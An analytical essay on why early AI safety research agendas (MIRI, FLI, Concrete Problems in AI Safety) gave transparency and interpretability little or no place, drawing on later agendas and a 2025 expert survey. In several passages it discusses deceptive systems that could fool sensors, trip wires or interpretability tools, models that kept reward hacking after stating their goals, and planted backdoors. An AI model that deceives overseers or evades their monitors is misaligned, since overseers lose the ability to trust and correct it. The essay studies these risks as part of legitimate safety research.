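The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. It recommends that DARPA lead a programme on all three, and that the next national research plan make them a priority. Interpretability is now grouped with control of AI systems, which is closer to the concerns of the safety agendas than an analyst's false alarms were. The plan argues, much as DARPA did in 2016, that people often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict,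 which makes it hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

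## Why none of the four documents listed transparency as a problem

By the end of 2016, DARPA had invited proposals for a programme on explaining AI systems, and US government planners had put transparency first among their headings for AI safety. The four safety agendas gave it a smaller place or none at all:

| Document | Sense of transparency | Where it appears | Role | What the authors proposed instead |
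|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent-foundations agenda (2014) | None | Nowhere | Left out | A theory of why a system should behave well; agents with no reason to deceive |
| FLI priorities (2015) | Openness of institutions | A question about autonomous weapons | Left out as a technical subject | Verification, validity, security and control |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Goals an observer can infer; openness with an overseer; understanding a model's internals | Under side effects; under scalable oversight; in a list of related problems | Possible remedy; possible by-product; neighbouring topic | Better rewards, trip wires and statistical checks |
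| MIRI's machine-learning agenda (2016) | Understanding a system's reasons for its decisions | Mainly in the related work for informed oversight | Help for an overseer | A report with every action |

Calling interpretability a "cross-cutting aid" is accurate only if the authors saw it as a means to an end and expected it to help with several of their problems.

The explanation that transparency was cross-cutting fits MIRI's machine-learning agenda best. Taylor and colleagues thought transparency could help an overseer judge a system's reasons, and that people might need to understand the hypotheses of a system that asks them questions. Transparency is therefore relevant to at least two of their eight topics, which makes it cross-cutting on a generous reading. MIRI's announcement of the agenda came close to making transparency the topic itself. It described informed oversight as "designing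 more transparent ML systems" that help operators understand why a system chose an action, though the agenda defines informed oversight more broadly.

*Concrete Problems* gives little support for calling transparency a cross-cutting aid to AI safety. The word "transparency" appears under two of its five problems, but in both places it concerns what an agent reveals through its behaviour. The only support concerning a system's internals is one sentence about "fruitful intersection" with neighbouring topics. That sentence also covers privacy, and nobody calls privacy research a cross-cutting aid to AI safety because of it.

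For the other two documents the phrase is simply wrong, since neither gives interpretability any role.

### Lists that were never meant to be complete

These absences are easy to overinterpret, because the lists weren't meant to be complete. Russell and colleagues called their topics examples and warned that the list was not exhaustive. Taylor and colleagues wrote the same of their eight topics, and Amodei and colleagues aimed to highlight "a few" problems. FLI's longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, said that some important questions were probably missing and expressed the hope that grant applicants would suggest topics its contributors hadn't thought of.

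None of the four documents gives a reason for leaving transparency off its list. The authors did explain how they chose the topics they included, so any explanation of the omission has to combine those principles with a guess about how they applied to transparency.

### Sorting by kind of failure

Russell and colleagues matched each area of robustness research to a way in which a system can fail, and Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong. Both schemes are explicit in the papers, but the claim that they kept transparency out is an inference. It is a reasonable one because opacity hides failures rather than causing them.

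However, both schemes had room for noticing failures. FLI's question about control was "I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", and "How would I know?" could have come just before it. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model in unfamiliar conditions to perform well often and to detect, by statistical means, when it was performing badly. A person who inspected the model could also detect such failures.

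The Future of Life Institute's January 2017 map of the field kept the institute's four headings. Mallah adopted the oversight methods in *Concrete Problems* almost item by item, including distant supervision and hierarchical reinforcement learning, and listed transparency beside them, so the headings didn't prevent anyone from including it. Sorting by failure can explain why transparency had no heading of its own, but it doesn't explain well why transparency was missing from the entries under the headings.

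The explanation also fits MIRI's agendas poorly. Soares and Fallenstein divided their agenda by what an aligned system needs, not by how a system fails. Several topics in the machine-learning agenda are methods rather than failures, so it could have included transparency too. For example, "robust human imitation" means training a system to do what a trusted person would do, and "mild optimization" means designing a system to stop once it has achieved its goal fairly well.

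### Work that other people were doing

MIRI's authors said they preferred neglected topics, which is mainly why Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification. Taylor and colleagues said they spent less time on areas where they could build on existing research programmes and more on entirely new directions. Soares came closest to applying this reasoning to transparency when he said in 2015 that many other researchers were already working on it, but he didn't say this was why the agenda omitted it.

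The authors didn't apply the principle consistently. Taylor and colleagues included human imitation as a topic, although they thought a large portion of research on supervised learning could count as work on it. Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration, which they considered arguably the most studied of their five problems. They handled its large literature by pointing readers to two thorough reviews and briefly describing the main approaches, and they could have done the same for transparency.

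The existing literature on transparency should have made *Concrete Problems* more likely to list it as a problem. According to MIRI, the paper starts with the long-term problems that apply most to present systems, because those are the easiest to connect to what AI researchers are already doing. Work on visualising networks was easy to connect in this way, and Olah had done some of it himself.

The fact that many researchers were already working on transparency is a better reason for leaving it out in July 2016 than in 2014. When MIRI released its first agenda in December 2014, the papers by Zeiler and Fergus and by Simonyan and colleagues were about a year old, and LIME was more than a year away. Even in 2016, none of the work that Taylor and colleagues reviewed had dealt with systems able to manipulate their supervisors. Soares and Fallenstein's test was whether ordinary AI research would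 solve a problem anyway, and Taylor and colleagues' review suggests it was not about to solve transparency for such systems.

### Experiments with a clear result

Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and proposed experiments for each of the five they chose. One is to train an agent on a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but let it see its reward on only a random 10 per cent of episodes. Anyone can then compare learning curves to check whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that sees every reward.

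Another proposal is to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test whether its confidence is still accurate on noisy or accented speech. Suppose it assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 words and gets 650 right. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too high, and a version that is only 5 points too high is better. Suppose it also highlights the part of the recording it relied on for each word. The experimenter has no list of correct highlights to compare these with, so can't easily tell whether one version's explanations are better than another's.

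The claim that this difficulty kept transparency off the list is an inference, but it fits what the team said it was looking for. The difficulty was real, as later sanity checks on saliency maps showed, but researchers could already get around it by planting a known fault and counting how many people found it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the background, and their preprint came out in February 2016, four months before *Concrete Problems*.

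The team also didn't require that a problem already have a good experiment. They called their ideas on side effects and reward hacking preliminary. For reward hacking, they suggested designing experiments that could induce the problem and test solutions, because most earlier work had been theoretical. They could have set transparency researchers a similar task. The lack of an agreed measure probably made transparency a less convenient choice but didn't rule it out.

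### Classifiers and agents

Amodei and colleagues thought accidents would matter more as reinforcement learning improved, environments became more complex and systems became more autonomous. They wrote that a system that only gives recommendations to people usually has "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas one that controls an industrial process can do harm that people can't necessarily correct. Most of the transparency tools of 2016 explained single outputs, such as the label on a photograph, so they were best suited to the systems the team worried about least.

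People would have learned much less about an agent from the same tools. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes a trolley across the room, and a saliency map shows at every step that its network is responding mainly to the trolley. The map doesn't show whether the robot is moving the trolley to clean the floor underneath or to block the door. To find that out, an overseer would need to know what the robot predicts will happen several steps later. And if the robot doesn't wait for approval, an explanation of its action may come too late to be useful.

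Nobody on the team said they left transparency out because there were few tools for agents, and that shortage can explain only part of the omission. A research agenda exists largely to list things that nobody can do yet, so the shortage was also a reason to call for such tools. Much of the team's discussion of distributional shift also concerns systems that only make predictions. They worried, for instance, about a classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody thinks to check it, and existing tools might already have helped with that case.

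### Systems with something to hide

Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work for systems much more capable than those of 2016. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it relied on the system not knowing a discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy. A transparency tool that works only while the system is unaware of it would fail this test. For similar reasons, they rejected ever more elaborate sensors as a way to check that a system had delivered a real sandwich, because a capable enough system might fool all the sensors at once. The same objection could apply to a tool for reading a network, since it is a sensor directed at the system itself.

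This explanation has the most direct support, because the authors wrote that existing transparency work didn't deal with such systems. But their standard was for solutions, and a problem can belong on a list because no solution meets the standard yet, as was the case with informed oversight, which they did list.

FLI's contributors had drawn the opposite conclusion in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, arguing that the same danger made transparency more important. FLI dates its web copy of the survey to 25 January 2016, so the argument was public well before either of that year's agendas.

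The worry about deceptive systems also doesn't explain why *Concrete Problems* didn't list transparency as a problem. Amodei and colleagues recommended trip wires while admitting that a capable agent might see through them, so they were willing to include methods that a clever system could defeat.

No single explanation covers all four documents. Soares and Fallenstein had no system to inspect and wanted theory first. FLI's article reflects a preference for guarantees, and probably also the need to shorten a much longer list. *Concrete Problems* most likely left transparency off its list because of how the team sorted accidents and because the team wanted measurable experiments. The machine-learning agenda is the easiest to explain because it does discuss transparency, under a problem that transparency might help solve.

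### What Olah and Amodei said

Olah announced *Concrete Problems* on Google's research blog in June 2016. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and that concerns needed a basis in real machine-learning research. This requirement explains the paper's practical style, but not why its list of problems leaves out transparency, since a study of what a network has learned would have met the requirement as easily as a study of safe exploration.

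Olah later led interpretability research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he and Amodei founded with several colleagues in 2021. That year he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that part of his motivation was curiosity. Neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program directly, and he wanted to know how they do them.

Olah also had reasons to do with safety, which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarised in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah hoped that people could audit a system for problems before using it, and that they could give it feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. In reply to the fear that capable systems would be impossible to read, he guessed that the difficulty wouldn't rise steadily with capability. Very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat better ones may be hard because their concepts are confused. Still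 better ones may use clearer concepts that people recognise, until at some point the concepts become alien. If this conjecture is right, a method that fails on a mediocre network could work on a better one.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately come from its opacity and would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote in 2016, had listed understanding the system among related topics. The two views are compatible, since an interpretable robot with a bad objective would still do damage if nobody examined it in time, but the later one makes opacity much more central.

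He also compared interpretability to a test set, the examples researchers keep out of training so they can test a model fairly. Methods such as human feedback shape the model's behaviour, and interpretability should then check that behaviour independently. He wanted it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

These statements are poor evidence of what the team thought in 2016. By 2025 researchers had tools that did not exist when *Concrete Problems* came out, and language models had become the main concern. Amodei also runs a company that has invested heavily in interpretability, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

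### Agendas from 2020 onwards

If the way a list is sorted affects whether it includes transparency, lists sorted differently should treat transparency differently. Three later documents allow a rough test of this, and two of them share authors with the 2016 agendas.

In 2020, Andrew Critch, who had co-written MIRI's machine-learning agenda, and David Krueger, who had given feedback on *Concrete Problems*, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It lists 29 research directions, organised around delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. To delegate well, people must be able to comprehend a system, instruct it and control it. Transparency and explainability is the first direction under comprehension in the simplest case, where one person (or one group acting together) delegates to one system. It would be strange for an agenda with a category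 for comprehension to leave transparency out.

Critch and Krueger also wrote that many of their directions could count as approaches to the broader priorities in the FLI article. That is further evidence that FLI's headings were broad enough to include transparency, at least as a means.

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) evaluates complete plans by whether the training objective is good, whether the resulting model would pursue it, and whether the plan could compete with less careful ways of building AI. Three of the 11 plans have "transparency tools" in their names, including one that combines them with ordinary reinforcement learning. In another, "microscope AI", people train a model to make predictions but don't let it act. They study its internals to learn what it has discovered, and then use that knowledge themselves. Transparency is a means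 in these plans, but an essential one, since microscope AI would not work if nobody could understand the model's internals.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) is a more direct comparison, because Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman of the *Concrete Problems* team wrote it with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. *Concrete Problems* (2016) had sorted problems by where the design process went wrong, and had no heading for detecting hidden faults. *Unsolved Problems* sorts them by what people can do about hazards, and gives "monitoring", or identifying hazards, a category alongside robustness, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring includes discovering unexpected functions inside a model, such as a backdoor that an attacker has planted.

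The category is wider than interpretability, though, because people can also monitor a model by watching for unusual inputs, without understanding how the model works.

All three documents fit the sorting explanation but can't establish it. By 2020, Olah and others had moved from visualising single units to tracing how units combine into larger mechanisms, so transparency might have been listed under any scheme. This objection applies less to Mallah's map, which appeared only six months after the last of the four agendas. The map suggests that the agenda authors' interests mattered at least as much as their headings.

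### How experts ranked interpretability in 2025

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security. For each area, the researchers rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" is the product of its two average ratings, up to a maximum of 25.

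Two of the top 15 areas concern interpretability. The table shows them with some of the areas that ranked higher (an LLM is a large language model):

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
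| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 12 | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |

The exact ranks mean very little. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and heard from 53, who rated only the areas they knew. Three people rated the importance of mechanistic understanding and four rated its tractability. If one of those four had rated it one point higher, its promise score would have been 5 × 3.75 = 18.75, and it would have ranked sixth. One point lower would have given 16.25 and taken it out of the top 15. It arguably shouldn't have been on the list, because O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, and its tractability rating was 3.5.

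The experts may also have favoured their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them because they had written papers used as examples of each area, and couldn't check for this bias because the answers were anonymous.

All three people who rated the importance of mechanistic understanding gave it the maximum score, but its tractability ratings were much lower. Eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem about the diamond in the vault, had a similar gap, with 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. A topic can therefore seem very important to the people who know it and still do badly on a list that favours quick, measurable progress, as *Concrete Problems* more or less did.

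Nine of the survey's top 15 areas emphasise evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Much of that work is meant to find out whether a system can or will do something dangerous, which is often possible without knowing how the system works inside. The survey therefore doesn't clearly show that the field came to see interpretability as the main problem.

### Whether a supporting role was right

There is a good case for treating transparency as a means, as Taylor and colleagues did. Understanding a system doesn't make it safe. Yan and Hewitt's models, for example, cheated almost as much after learning to state their goals. People want transparency for some further use, and an agenda that names that use also provides a test of success. For informed oversight, the test is whether a tool helps someone judge an action that the system understands better than they do. Researchers without such a test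 may settle for pictures that look convincing, and guided backpropagation shows how easily that can happen. Some safety problems may not need interpretability at all, since monitors that don't use a model's internals have done nearly as well in several experiments as monitors that do.

One reply is that nobody takes responsibility for a tool that many people share. Suppose a team can spend a year on a method that only reduces reward hacking, worth 5 units of safety. It could instead build a tool for reading networks, worth 3 units for each of four problems: reward hacking, side effects, scalable oversight and distributional shift. The tool is worth 12 units in total, but a team responsible only for reward hacking compares 5 with 3 and chooses the method. Teams working on the other problems may do the same. If transparency has its own heading, someone is responsible for considering all 12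 units. The argument fails if the tool helps with only one problem, and in 2016 nobody had shown that it would help with four.

Designers also build a special method to detect a failure they already have in mind. A trip wire, for example, catches an agent that takes one particular bait. Someone who reads a model without a particular failure in mind may find a fault nobody had listed, such as the pneumonia model's low risk ratings for people with asthma.

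Amodei's comparison with a test set also suggests that an interpretability tool catches more of what a behavioural test misses when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the behavioural test misses half of all deceptive systems and the interpretability tool misses 40 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. If the same systems tend to fool both, both could miss as many as 40 per cent, and the behavioural test would add nothing to the interpretability tool. So a tool that a deceptive system can sometimes defeat may still be very valuable, provided that learning to pass the behavioural test doesn't also teach the system to defeat the tool. Researchers can study when that condition holds without having a particular safety problem in mind, so this open question could justify a separate heading.

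The argument that interpretability had a supporting role defends only one of the four agendas, because only Taylor and colleagues proposed a use for it.
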